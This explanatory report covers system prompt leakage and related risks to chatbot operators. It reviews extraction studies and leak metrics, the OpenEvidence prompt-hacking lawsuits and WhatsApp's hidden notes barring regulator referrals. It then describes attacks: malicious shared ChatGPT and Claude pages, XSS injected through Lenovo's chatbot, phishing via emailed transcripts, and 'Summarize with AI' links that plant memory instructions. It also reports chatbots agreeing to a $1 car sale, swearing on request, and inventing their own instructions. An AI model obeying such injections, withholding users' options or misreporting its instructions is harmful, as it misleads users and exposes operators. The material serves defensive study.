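*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines leakage as the unauthorised reconstruction of protected instructions from a model's outputs. The reconstruction may match the instructions exactly, match them almost exactly or express the same meaning in entirely different words, and it may take one question or several.

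A verbatim copy is the easiest kind to recognise, because the library's own sentence appears in the answer. The chatbot can also disclose the same rule in other words, by saying that it has to stick to library topics, or in a French translation that has hardly a word in common with the original. *The Model's Tell* (2026), a study of how to detect leakage attacks, tests verbatim and semantic leakage separately.

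A chatbot can also reveal its system prompt a little at a time. It might mention a subject it avoids in one answer and how long its replies should be in another. Someone who collects enough of these details can reconstruct most of the instructions.

A visitor can reconstruct a chatbot's instructions from its behaviour, even if it discloses nothing about them. If it answers every question about the library and declines every question about football, tax and gardening, the visitor can work out the rule. According to OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, attackers can almost certainly learn many of a service's restrictions this way without seeing the exact wording. Willison (2024) described research that automated the process by training a separate model to guess hidden prompts from public pairs of questions and answers.

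A secrecy rule can't stop people from inferring a system prompt from a chatbot's behaviour, because the chatbot reveals its other rules by following them. But this method would miss, for example, an instruction about what to do in a flood until somebody asked about one, and it can't distinguish between differently worded prompts that produce the same behaviour.

### Scoring a leak when the real prompt is known

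Researchers who choose the hidden prompt themselves can check a leak by comparing the model's output with the original. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested 11 models this way in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, using 853 prompts from three collections. They sent 105 requests per prompt, or 15 on GPT-4 to save money, and then submitted a single best guess at the prompt. The models had no instruction to keep the prompts secret.

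Their stricter measure, exact match, counts a guess as successful only if every sentence of the real prompt appears in it word for word. Their looser measure, approximate match, requires

LCS(prompt, guess) ÷ length of prompt ≥ 0.9

where LCS is the length of the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The table gives the average success rates across the three collections for five of the models.

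| Model | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 42.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |

These models are now of historical interest, but the gap between the columns still shows how much the leak rate depends on the measure used. Vicuna 1.5 13B leaked less than half of its prompts by one measure and nearly all of them by another.

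Neither measure penalizes text that the guess adds, so a guess with all of Millbrook's instructions plus an invented ban on politics would pass both. The looser measure also allows small changes that matter a great deal. A guess that omits only one "not" from a 100-token prompt scores 99%.

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which similarity scores rate a sentence with the opposite meaning above a faithful paraphrase. The original sentence instructs an agent to access a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. The paper compares it with a version in which the agent must refuse to do all three, and with a faithful paraphrase laid out as structured data. On ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap by the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, the reversed version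 scored 84 out of 100 and the paraphrase 27. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, the reversed version scored 97 and the paraphrase 87.

Li and colleagues found that recovery became less complete as prompts grew longer and more structured, and the deployed prompts in their collection ran to 4,000 tokens or more. One of Zhang and colleagues' three collections excluded prompts over 256 tokens. Their rates therefore can't be applied to a large commercial assistant, though Millbrook's three sentences would have been well under the 256-token limit.

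Exact matching misses some real leaks. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), a study of private data in agent systems, annotators found 100 leaks in 200 samples. Of these, 88 contained an exact copy of a private item. The other 12 revealed useful meaning without one, so a program that looked only for exact copies would have missed them.

### Testing with a single secret

Model providers often use a narrower test, in which the system prompt contains one secret, such as a PIN, and a rule against revealing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls its version "system prompt extraction", although it measures only whether a malicious user can obtain the secret. Scoring is simple because the secret is either in the reply or not, but a model could pass the test and still reveal the rest of its prompt.

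Newer models do well on such tests. When Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5 Mini on the password game Gandalf, it kept the password secret in 98% to 99% of cases even before their extra training. In another test, the operator's instructions contained the answer to a maths problem, and the model was allowed to give a student hints but not the answer. It succeeded in 96% to 97% of cases before the training and 99% after.

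On Guo and colleagues' harmless tasks, such as those with a password that wasn't confidential, the retrained model answered correctly every time, so it wasn't keeping everything secret. The original model answered 79% correctly.

Progress hasn't been uniform. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main, the faster of its two principal GPT-5 models, had become worse at its instruction-hierarchy tests, which include the one for extracting a secret. The 99.99% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra covers instruction conflicts in general, so it isn't a leakage rate.

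### How often do deployed assistants leak?

Results from assistants in public use look much worse. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 of them, 200 from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They took hostile questions from public collections and put each one to every assistant ten times. By their count, 1,064 assistants (89%) revealed system-prompt content, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5% across platforms.

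About 52% of the assistants that leaked had a secrecy rule in their prompts. The researchers couldn't read the prompts of the 136 assistants that didn't leak, so this figure doesn't show how much the rules helped. But at least about 80% of the assistants with a secrecy rule leaked, which is the share if all 136 had one.

These figures are consistent with the providers' results. An assistant counted as leaking if any of the hostile questions worked on it reliably, while the providers score each attempt separately. Nearly half of the leaking assistants had no secrecy rule to break, whereas the providers' tests always include one. The assistants also ran on various models, and a short password is easier to keep secret than the gist of a page of instructions.

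*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models in January 2026 and found that a simple secrecy rule made the prompts recovered from four leading models only 6% less similar to the real ones. In the same tests, 11 of 41 models named the wrong company as their developer.

### Checking a leak when nobody has the original

A model that misnames its own developer can also misreport its instructions. When asked for its system prompt, it may produce text that looks right because it resembles other services' prompts. It can also invent headings, firm rules and a confidentiality notice, which make the text more convincing.

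Someone outside the company usually has no original to compare a leaked prompt with. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the responses to differently worded requests, each made in a fresh conversation. If the responses all contain the same text, the model is less likely to have made it up.

To apply this idea, they trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 16,000 extractions from prompts they knew. The model takes one extraction, along with others from the same service, and estimates how much of the real prompt that extraction contains. They used the extraction with the highest estimate as their guess. When the estimate was above 90%, the guess was correct more than 90% of the time for every model they plotted except Alpaca-7B, for which it was correct 80% of the time.

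The following invented example shows why agreement is useful and where it can mislead. Suppose someone asks Millbrook's chatbot for its instructions in four separate conversations, with a different wording each time. The answers contain these sentences, among others:

| Sentence | Answers containing it | In the real prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss nothing but the library. | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Saturday hours: 10:00 to 16:00. | 3 of 4 | Yes |
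| Be polite and concise. | 4 of 4 | No |
| Do not discuss politics. | 1 of 4 | No |

A simple count correctly ranks the sentence about politics last. But it also ranks the invented line about politeness above the genuine opening hours, because it doesn't account for how likely the model was to invent each sentence.

Suppose the model repeats a real sentence in 90% of conversations. If the line about politeness were not in the prompt, the model might still produce it 70% of the time, because so many chatbots have a similar instruction. It would seldom hit on those particular Saturday hours by chance, perhaps 5% of the time. The strength of the evidence is then the probability of the observed answers if the sentence is real, divided by their probability if it is invented:

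politeness, 4 of 4: (0.9 ÷ 0.7)⁴ ≈ 2.7

Saturday hours, 3 of 4: (0.9³ × 0.1) ÷ (0.05³ × 0.95) ≈ 614

Three answers with the specific hours are therefore much better evidence than four with the stock line about politeness. Someone who started with even odds would still see a 27% chance, after those four answers, that the politeness line was made up.

Even the larger number is evidence rather than proof, because the calculation assumes that the four answers are independent. They all come from the same model, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the others. The opening hours could also have come from a passage retrieved from the library's website, which would make them part of the hidden context but not of the system prompt.

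In March 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared the system prompt they had recovered from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a published version dated nine days earlier. Their extractions in several languages agreed with one another, but they consistently lacked three sentences from the published text and had an extra one about not being able to open links. Zhang and colleagues thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime. But the extractions would also have agreed if the model consistently left out the same three sentences.

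The best way to check a leaked prompt is to ask whoever wrote it. Yang and colleagues did this when they could find the developer's contact details. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same question produced consistent content in at least seven of ten repetitions and two researchers independently confirmed it. Repeating a question mostly shows that the answer is stable. A model that gave the same invented answer 80% of the time would meet the seven-of-ten threshold in about 88% of tests. The reviewers may have caught some of these cases, but the 89% leakage rate probably includes a few convincing but invented prompts.

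Operators can check a leak much more easily because they have the original prompt. Millbrook can compare any suspicious answer with its own instructions, unless a plugin company has added text that the library can't see.

### When the question looks harmless

Yang and colleagues tried to stop leaks by screening questions with DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, but it flagged only 38.3% of the hostile questions in their benchmark. They say the rate was low because DataSentinel is designed to detect attempts to replace the model's task, which requests for the system prompt often don't contain.

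Nayan and colleagues point out that asking about a chatbot's guidelines isn't malicious in itself, and neither is asking for more precise wording. The purpose may become clear only from the whole series of questions. Their detector analyses the whole series, but it has access to neither the answers nor the protected prompt. It can therefore detect behaviour that resembles extraction, but it can't determine whether anything has leaked.

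*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, November 2026) describes an exercise by the security company Quarkslab. A customer-support assistant refused direct questions about itself and did not reveal its system prompt, but it exposed other internal data when the form of its answer changed.

A secrecy rule may protect the text it names but not the rest of the hidden context. If Millbrook forbade its chatbot to reveal "these instructions", the model might not apply the rule to a retrieved staff document or the output of a catalogue search. The chatbot would still pass a test that asked only for the system prompt. Screening questions might not help either, since a visitor can ask about an ordinary library matter and receive internal data in the reply. The library would have to check the answer to detect that leak.

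## Does it matter if a system prompt becomes public?

How much a leak matters depends on what the prompt contains. Suppose Millbrook also hires out a meeting room and has drafted two prompts for its chatbot:

```
Prompt A: Discuss nothing but the library.
          Be friendly and keep answers short.

Prompt B: Password for the room-booking system: heron-42.
          If a visitor says the room is too expensive,
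          offer 10% off.
```

Prompt A sets only scope and tone, while Prompt B contains a password and a discount rule. Leaking Prompt B would be worse for the library's security, but it is less clear which prompt a competitor or a member of the public would have more reason to read.

### Assume that visitors can read it

OWASP wrote in its 2025 list that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and should not serve as a security control. If a prompt containing a password leaks, the mistake was putting the password in the prompt.

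OWASP extends the argument to limits and permissions. It gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt includes a $5,000 daily transaction limit, and warns that attackers who learn the limit could get around it. That would work only if the bank relied on the chatbot to enforce the limit. If the bank's payment software checks every transaction, customers who know the limit still can't exceed it.

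Millbrook could follow this advice by moving the password into its booking software. The chatbot would send booking requests to that software, which would log in itself, so the password would never enter the context window. The software should also reject any discount above 10%, because a visitor might otherwise get the chatbot to offer 90%.

The discount rule would still cost the library money if it leaked. Every visitor who had read it would say the room was too expensive, and the software would correctly give each of them 10% off. The rule is useful only while most people don't know about it, and better enforcement can't change that. Millbrook would have to replace it with a condition that software can check, such as whether the customer is a registered charity.

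Prompt A could stay as it is, although all it does is control behaviour, and OWASP also advises operators to avoid using system prompts for that where possible. The library could add a separate program to check that each answer is about the library, but a football report does so little damage that the prompt may be enough.

The 2026 list replaced this entry with Hidden Context Exposure, which ranks eighth. As Invicti explains, the new entry covers all of the hidden context, not just the system prompt. Its severity scale runs from "informational", which would suit a leak of Prompt A, to "critical", for disclosures that could help an attacker run code on the operator's systems or steal large amounts of data.

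OWASP now treats exposure of a system prompt mainly as something that makes other risks worse. An attacker who knows the operator's rules can target them more precisely with an injection, and one who has read the tool descriptions knows what a successful injection could make the model do.

The argument is more convincing for tools than for rules. OWASP also thinks that attackers can work out most restrictions from a chatbot's behaviour, so they would learn almost nothing new from a copy of Prompt A. But if Millbrook's chatbot had a function for cancelling bookings, they might never discover it through ordinary conversation.

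### The commercial case for secrecy

A company may want to keep its prompt from competitors even if the prompt contains no passwords, because writing it took time and money. OpenEvidence, a US company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from medical research, made this argument when it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025.

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) describes the prompt as the product of years of investment and experimentation, which only a handful of employees may see. OpenEvidence argues that companies would have less reason to do such work if rivals could take the results by questioning a chatbot. It accepts that competitors test each other's products, which it likens to a soda maker buying and tasting a rival's drink, but it likens extracting the prompt to sneaking onto the rival's premises for the recipe.

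OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's chief medical officer registered for an account in September 2024 with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida. In November, according to the complaint, he tried to get the system prompt by entering dozens of prompt injections, many mixed with medical questions.

The complaint states these attempts as fact, but it alleges only "on information and belief" that Pathway obtained all or part of the prompt. Lawyers use that phrase for something their client suspects but can't yet show. OpenEvidence still asked the court to make Pathway hand over its source code for inspection and to order the destruction of any product derived from the prompt.

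Pathway Medical denied taking anything. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) says the case concerned a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. It adds that the medical officer, a doctor licensed in Canada, had used his real name, and that OpenEvidence's own staff had registered on Pathway's service with invalid identification numbers.

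The table gives four of the five legal claims with Pathway's answers. Both columns contain the parties' arguments, not findings by a court.

| Claim | What OpenEvidence alleged | How Pathway answered |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Pathway used deception to obtain the prompt, or threatened to | OpenEvidence never identified what was secret in the prompt, and described only attempts |
| Unauthorised computer access | The medical officer got in with somebody else's credentials | The law doesn't apply to public websites, and Pathway obtained nothing |
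| Breach of contract | The terms of use forbid impersonation and getting around protective measures | Unregistered visitors never have to accept the terms, and OpenEvidence suffered no harm |
| Circumvention of copyright protection | Prompt injection bypassed the technical barriers around OpenEvidence's software | Using an ordinary account and typing questions bypasses nothing |

The fifth claim, unfair competition under Massachusetts law, rested on the same alleged theft.

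Some of Pathway's answers are weaker than others. Its argument about the terms of use applies to visitors without an account, but the medical officer had one. Pathway also argued that he could have asked the same questions without logging in, but according to OpenEvidence, the public could ask only two questions a week, so even two dozen would have taken 12 weeks.

Pathway Medical cited a 2024 report in which, it said, the US Copyright Office concluded that hostile prompts don't count as circumvention because nothing technical distinguishes them from ordinary ones. That conclusion would matter for every public chatbot, but the passage Pathway quotes is about research on AI safeguards, not a company putting questions to a rival's product.

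The trade-secret claim interested lawyers most, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025). Under US law, the owner of a trade secret must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because other people don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details that a model freely gives out can still be trade secrets.

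OpenEvidence could point to confidentiality agreements, terms of use and training that taught its model to resist injections. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a legal guide, predicts that courts in Massachusetts will keep giving weight to contractual and technical limits like these. But it also notes that OpenEvidence could hardly lock its prompt away, since a public service had to use it. Yang and colleagues found that 89% of deployed assistants leaked, which suggests that many prompts are easy to get. The legal question is then whether tricking a chatbot is a proper way to get them.

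The Pathway case ended without an answer. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity, a telehealth company it was suing over similar allegations, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the suit without prejudice, which left it free to sue again, and planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case instead. A third suit, against Veracity Health, ended in a settlement soon afterwards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

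Doximity asked the court to dismiss the remaining case, and in November 2025 two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts for a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that the two companies settled in October 2026. The settlement does not establish whether anybody obtained a prompt.

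In one of the three suits, the defendants argued that the prompt was not a secret because anyone could ask the chatbot for it. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, an article from another law firm, likens asking for the prompt to buying a device and taking it apart to see how it works. OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade-secret and copyright claims but kept its breach-of-contract claim. An operator who wants legal protection may therefore find its terms of use more dependable than trade-secret law, if visitors have to accept them.

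None of these theories would give Prompt A much protection, because many chatbots have similar instructions and copying them would save a competitor about a minute. The discount rule in Prompt B is a better candidate because its value depends on secrecy, but a lawsuit can't make the rule secret again once visitors have seen it. Millbrook would have to change the password whatever a court decided.

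The commercial argument for keeping a prompt secret is strongest when the prompt is long and the company has refined it through testing, but even then it is easy to exaggerate. OpenEvidence claimed that its prompt represents the model's "underlying algorithms". A rival with a copy of the prompt would have the instructions, but not the model or the supply of new medical research that OpenEvidence credits for its advantage.

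### Instructions that users would want to read

A prompt can also matter to the people who use the service. In October 2026 Dan Saltman, the founder of Redact, which sells tools for deleting social media posts, went through 545 of WhatsApp's help pages. In *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), he reported that 80 of the pages contained a total of 102 blocks of text for an AI system. The blocks were in the pages' source code but did not appear on screen.

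Most were harmless, but two were more troubling. Among the harmless ones, *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions notes explaining that refunds for a paid version of WhatsApp go through the app store.

One note was about users who can't delete their account because they have lost their phone or number. The chatbot was supposed to explain that WhatsApp removes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 in the US. The note also included the instruction "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

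The other note applied whenever a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. It barred the chatbot from referring to privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, even if the user brought them up, but it did say that users should consult a qualified legal professional. Saltman contrasts these rules with WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe, which informs users of their right to complain to a regulator.

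WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had put them on the public pages. A spokesperson said the company wants its chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". The notes disappeared between October 15 and October 18.

The finding can be checked without relying on Redact, which has a commercial interest in stories about deleting accounts. The Internet Archive's October 9 copy of the account-deletion page contains the note, which is gone from the October 18 copy. WIRED's journalists checked the archived code themselves, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), and WhatsApp confirmed what the notes were for. The two copies don't show how long the notes had been there before October, a question that Rijo's *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (2026)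 also raises.

WhatsApp's explanation fits the note about legal action better than the one about regulators. A chatbot that misstates the law could mislead a user and create trouble for the company, so sending people to a lawyer is reasonable. But telling someone that a regulator accepts complaints is a referral, not legal advice, and WhatsApp's own privacy policy does the same. The notes are evidence of what WhatsApp wanted from its chatbot, but not of how the chatbot answered, since models sometimes ignore their instructions.

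Nobody had to question the chatbot to get these notes. They were attached to individual help pages, so they may not have been part of the system prompt, though they would count as hidden context under OWASP's 2026 entry. The leak was probably minor technically, because the two notes contained no passwords and gave no access to WhatsApp's systems. But the note about regulators hid a useful option from users locked out of their accounts.

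The case makes Prompt A look less trivial, because both troubling notes were largely rules about scope, like "Discuss nothing but the library." If Millbrook added a line telling the chatbot not to mention that borrowers can appeal against fines, a security review would still flag nothing in the prompt, but borrowers would have good reason to want to read it.

They would also have an interest in knowing Prompt B's discount rule, since people who don't complain about the price pay more. The public has no such interest in the password, because borrowers would learn nothing from it about how the library treats them.

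### Publishing the prompt on purpose

A company can avoid some of these arguments by publishing its prompt. Pathway Medical cited Anthropic, which publishes system prompts, to show that leading companies don't all treat them as secrets. Publication lets users see rules that affect them without extracting the prompt. It also gives the company a strong reason to keep passwords out of the prompt.

A published system prompt is only part of the hidden context. Anthropic's page can't include the instructions that Millbrook writes for its own chatbot, even if that chatbot runs on a Claude model. Retrieved passages and tool results vary from one question to the next, so a fixed text can't include them either. If WhatsApp's software added the notes to a request only when a question concerned the relevant help page, the company could have published its whole system prompt without revealing the notes.

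Readers also have to trust that the published text is the one in use. If companies published each version with the dates it was in use, it would be easier to explain mismatches like the one Zhang and colleagues found between Anthropic's published prompt and their extracted copy.

Millbrook could put Prompt A on its website today. It could publish Prompt B after removing the password, but the discount would then be an advertised offer.

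## What changes when the question or answer is shared with other people?

Suppose a visitor gets Millbrook's chatbot to write an insulting limerick about the head librarian, reads it and closes the page. The limerick has misled and offended nobody, because the visitor asked for it and nobody else has seen it. The library has only paid for a few hundred tokens.

Sharing a question or answer creates a possible victim, because the new reader did not choose the question and may not know what it was. Someone who sees only the limerick may think the chatbot insults library staff unprompted. A librarian who opens the conversation to help the visitor uses a browser that is logged in to the library's systems. Some of these harms don't depend on the model breaking a rule, so a more obedient model would not prevent them.

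### Screenshots of provoked answers

In the best-known cases, users shared only a picture of the conversation. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with anything the customer said. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a new Tahoe SUV for one dollar and called the offer legally binding. He posted the exchange online but did not get the car. A month later, a British customer trying to trace a parcel got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

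Those chatbots ran on models that are now several generations old, and current models would probably resist such simple requests more often. But screenshots are still unreliable evidence. A screenshot shows the company's name above the answer but can leave out the message that prompted it, and anyone with an image editor can change the words.

When someone shares a screenshot of a chatbot swearing, what prompted it matters to other customers. A chatbot that swears at everyone who asks about a parcel is a problem for all of them, while one that swears only on request mostly embarrasses the company. People who see the screenshot can't tell which happened, and the company can find out only if it kept a record of the conversation.

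Switching the chatbot off, as DPD did, prevents new screenshots but doesn't remove the old ones. The dealer could protect itself better by letting only its sales software issue offers and saying so in a notice beside the chatbot. A screenshot of the chatbot agreeing to sell a car for a dollar would still be funny, but fewer people would think the dealer had made an offer.

### Conversation pages on a trusted address

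ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants have a share button that copies a conversation to a web page that anyone with the link can open. Because the page comes from the provider's own server, it is better evidence than a screenshot, but it is also useful to criminals.

On December 5, 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an infected Mac. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the user had searched Google for how to clear disk space. Two of the top results were shared conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with xAI's Grok, hosted on the assistants' real websites. Attackers had created both conversations and pushed them up the search rankings. The user opened the ChatGPT page, then copied and ran the command it recommended, which installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

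Ten days later, Kaspersky (2025), another security company, reported a campaign that used paid search advertisements. People who searched for OpenAI's Atlas browser saw an advertisement for an installation guide on chatgpt.com. This guide was also a shared conversation. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* explains that the attackers wrote prompts to get the guide they wanted, then removed the earlier dialogue from view. A genuine shared page can therefore hide the prompts that produced an answer, as a screenshot can.

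A notice above the guide identified it as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and an anonymous user. The notice was accurate, but it helps only readers who see it and realise that the anonymous user could have arranged the text. Kaspersky found that ChatGPT advised against following the guide's instructions when asked about them, but readers of the shared page saw only the answer that the attacker wanted them to see.

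Attackers kept using the method in 2026. In May, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* (2026) described a similar campaign with shared Claude pages. A notice from Azerbaijan's computer emergency team, *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), reported shared ChatGPT pages that hardly looked like conversations. They displayed a false message that the website was down and directed people to a malicious desktop app. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* mentions another variant from August, a fake download of OpenAI's programming tool Codex.

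Kaspersky compares these pages with malicious files on Dropbox and phishing pages in Google Docs. Those services also let strangers publish text at an address that readers associate with a well-known company. The provider can delete a page once somebody reports it, but by then some readers may have followed its advice.

If Millbrook wanted shareable answers, it could put them at a separate web address from its official pages and leave out any links. It might also decide not to offer them if few people need a permanent page about Saturday opening hours.

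### Private questions in search results

Shared pages can also harm the person who asked the question, even without an attacker. In 2025 ChatGPT let users make a shared conversation discoverable by search engines. The magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 conversations in Google's results (Washington Times, 2025). The full number was probably much larger. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, puts it at almost 100,000.

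OpenAI at first called the option's label "sufficiently clear" (Fortune, 2025), but it removed the option on July 31, 2025. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the feature had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident, and that OpenAI was working to remove the pages from search engines. Willison (2025) presents the case as a design problem in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*. Many users made private conversations public without meaning to, even though they had to choose the option.

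Much the same thing happened with Claude a year later. On the weekend of July 25, 2026, Reddit users found that a particular Google search listed shared conversations. Nolan reports that some included cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and addresses. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines lists of shared conversations, and that the links are "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves".

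A shared conversation can appear in search results if someone posts its link on a public forum and a search engine's crawler fetches the page once. A user who chose to share the conversation with one colleague may not have expected that. *When AI Assistant Share Links Become Public Exposure* (2026), from the data-security company Varonis, explains that nearly all assistants put a long random identifier in the address. A common kind has 122 random bits, which allows about 5 × 10³⁶ addresses, too many for anyone to guess. This doesn't keep a page out of search results, because search engines don't find pages by guessing.

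A website can ask search engines to leave a page out of their results by adding a "noindex" instruction, and Varonis found that nearly every provider now does this. Google puts the responsibility on websites. In MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*, a Google spokesperson says that publishers have "full control" over whether search engines index their pages.

Varonis points out, though, that "noindex" only makes a page harder to find and that anyone with the address can still open it. By July 27 the Reddit users' search no longer listed the Claude conversations, but Nolan found that many of the links still worked. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that Google still listed some artifacts (documents, small apps and other files that people make with Claude).

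Archives may keep copies too. Varonis found that the Internet Archive had blocked access to most providers' shared pages, but that some ChatGPT conversations were still available under an older web address.

A service could limit access by requiring recipients to sign in or by making links expire after a few days. Both measures would make sharing less convenient, and they would not remove copies that people had already saved.

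### Answers that run in someone else's browser

A misleading page does damage only if a reader believes it, but if a website displays answers unsafely, just opening an answer can do damage.

In August 2025, the security news site Cybernews demonstrated an attack on Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A single 400-character message got Lena to put HTML, the language of web pages, into its answer (*Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection*, 2025). Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history. If the visitor then asked for a human, the support agent's browser opened the conversation and ran code contained in the HTML.

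The code sent the agent's session cookie to a server outside Lenovo. A session cookie is data that keeps a user logged in, so an attacker with a copy might be able to use the agent's account without a password. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) lists further risks, including data theft and sending support agents to malicious websites.

The attack worked because the browser ran the injected script as part of Lenovo's page. Browsers prevent a script on an attacker's own site from reading Lenovo's cookies, but a script inside Lenovo's page can read any cookie that Lenovo hasn't made off limits to scripts. The browser can't distinguish text that a chatbot wrote at a stranger's request from the rest of the page. This kind of attack is called cross-site scripting, or XSS, and is much older than chatbots.

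The usual repair is output encoding. Before the program puts an answer into a web page, it replaces every character that has a special meaning in HTML with a code for that character. A harmless example is an answer with tags for bold text:

```
The model's answer:   Open on <b>Saturday</b>
After encoding:       Open on &lt;b&gt;Saturday&lt;/b&gt;
```

Without encoding, the browser treats the tags as formatting and shows "Saturday" in bold. Encoding makes it display the tags as ordinary characters. An encoded script would also appear as text, and the browser would not run it.

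Encoding can guarantee that a browser treats the answer as text, much as a parameterised query guarantees that a database treats input as data. HTML has fixed rules about which characters begin a tag, so a program can make those characters harmless without understanding the answer. This works even if an attacker controls every word the model writes, provided the encoding suits the place where the answer appears. Text in a link's address, for example, needs different treatment from text in a paragraph.

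Operators who want bold text and lists can allow a few kinds of formatting and remove everything else. Cybernews also recommends a content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load scripts, images and fonts from. This adds protection if unsafe HTML gets through.

Cybernews also recommends a strict list of characters that visitors may type. This would probably help less, because the model can write an angle bracket that the visitor never typed. A page that displayed the visitor's own question without encoding it would have the same flaw as Lenovo's, even with no model involved.

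Lenovo confirmed the vulnerability and told Cybernews that it had fixed it "without putting our customers at risk", but didn't explain how. Cybernews warned that attackers might have run system commands or installed backdoors, but the researchers did not try either, so the evidence supports only cookie theft.

Eurostar, the cross-Channel rail company, had a similar problem. In December 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners publicly disclosed several flaws in its chatbot. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* lists HTML injection and chat identifiers that the service did not verify. The two could be more serious together than alone if an unverified identifier lets one visitor's text appear in a conversation that someone else opens. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the first report. It fixed some of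 the flaws, but the researchers did not know whether it had fixed them all.

### Transcripts sent from the company's address

Many chatbots offer to email a copy of the conversation. If visitors can enter any address, they can use the company's mail server to send their own text to anyone. People learn to spot phishing by checking for a false sender, but that check won't help here because the message comes from the company.

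Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, presented research on this at the security conference DEF CON 34 in 2026. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) write in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that most security teams would treat the basic transcript trick as informative rather than urgent. That is understandable if the email is plainly a chat log that includes the attacker's messages.

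One chatbot in the research had a more serious flaw. It also accepted messages by email without properly checking who sent them. De Ceukelaire could pose as a customer and get the chatbot to send that customer a phishing message from the company's support address. An impostor might also get such a chatbot to change account details or read out bills, if it could do those things. The research as a whole, including many other flaws, earned more than $50,000 in bounties.

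In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) advises operators to ask their vendor how the chatbot verifies a sender, because anyone can forge a "from" address. The chatbot could send a plain transcript only to an address the visitor has confirmed, or let the visitor download it.

Training the model to resist injection would not be enough to protect someone who receives a full transcript. The transcript includes the visitor's own messages, so the attacker's text would reach the recipient even if the chatbot refused every request.

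### Links that fill in the question

A link can also make the victim submit the attacker's words. Most major assistants accept a question as part of a web address and open with that question already in the text box. The feature has ordinary uses, and Millbrook could put a link on its events page that opens the chatbot with a question about hiring the meeting room.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using such links for hidden promotion. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page. The request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep a memory between conversations, so this instruction could affect their recommendations weeks later.

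Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in emailed links. The prompts came from 31 legitimate companies, including health and finance businesses and one security vendor. Free tools made the buttons easy to add.

These numbers count attempts to alter an assistant's memory, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked. But a search of email traffic would miss any button that people clicked on a website without emailing the link, so the practice may be more common than the count suggests.

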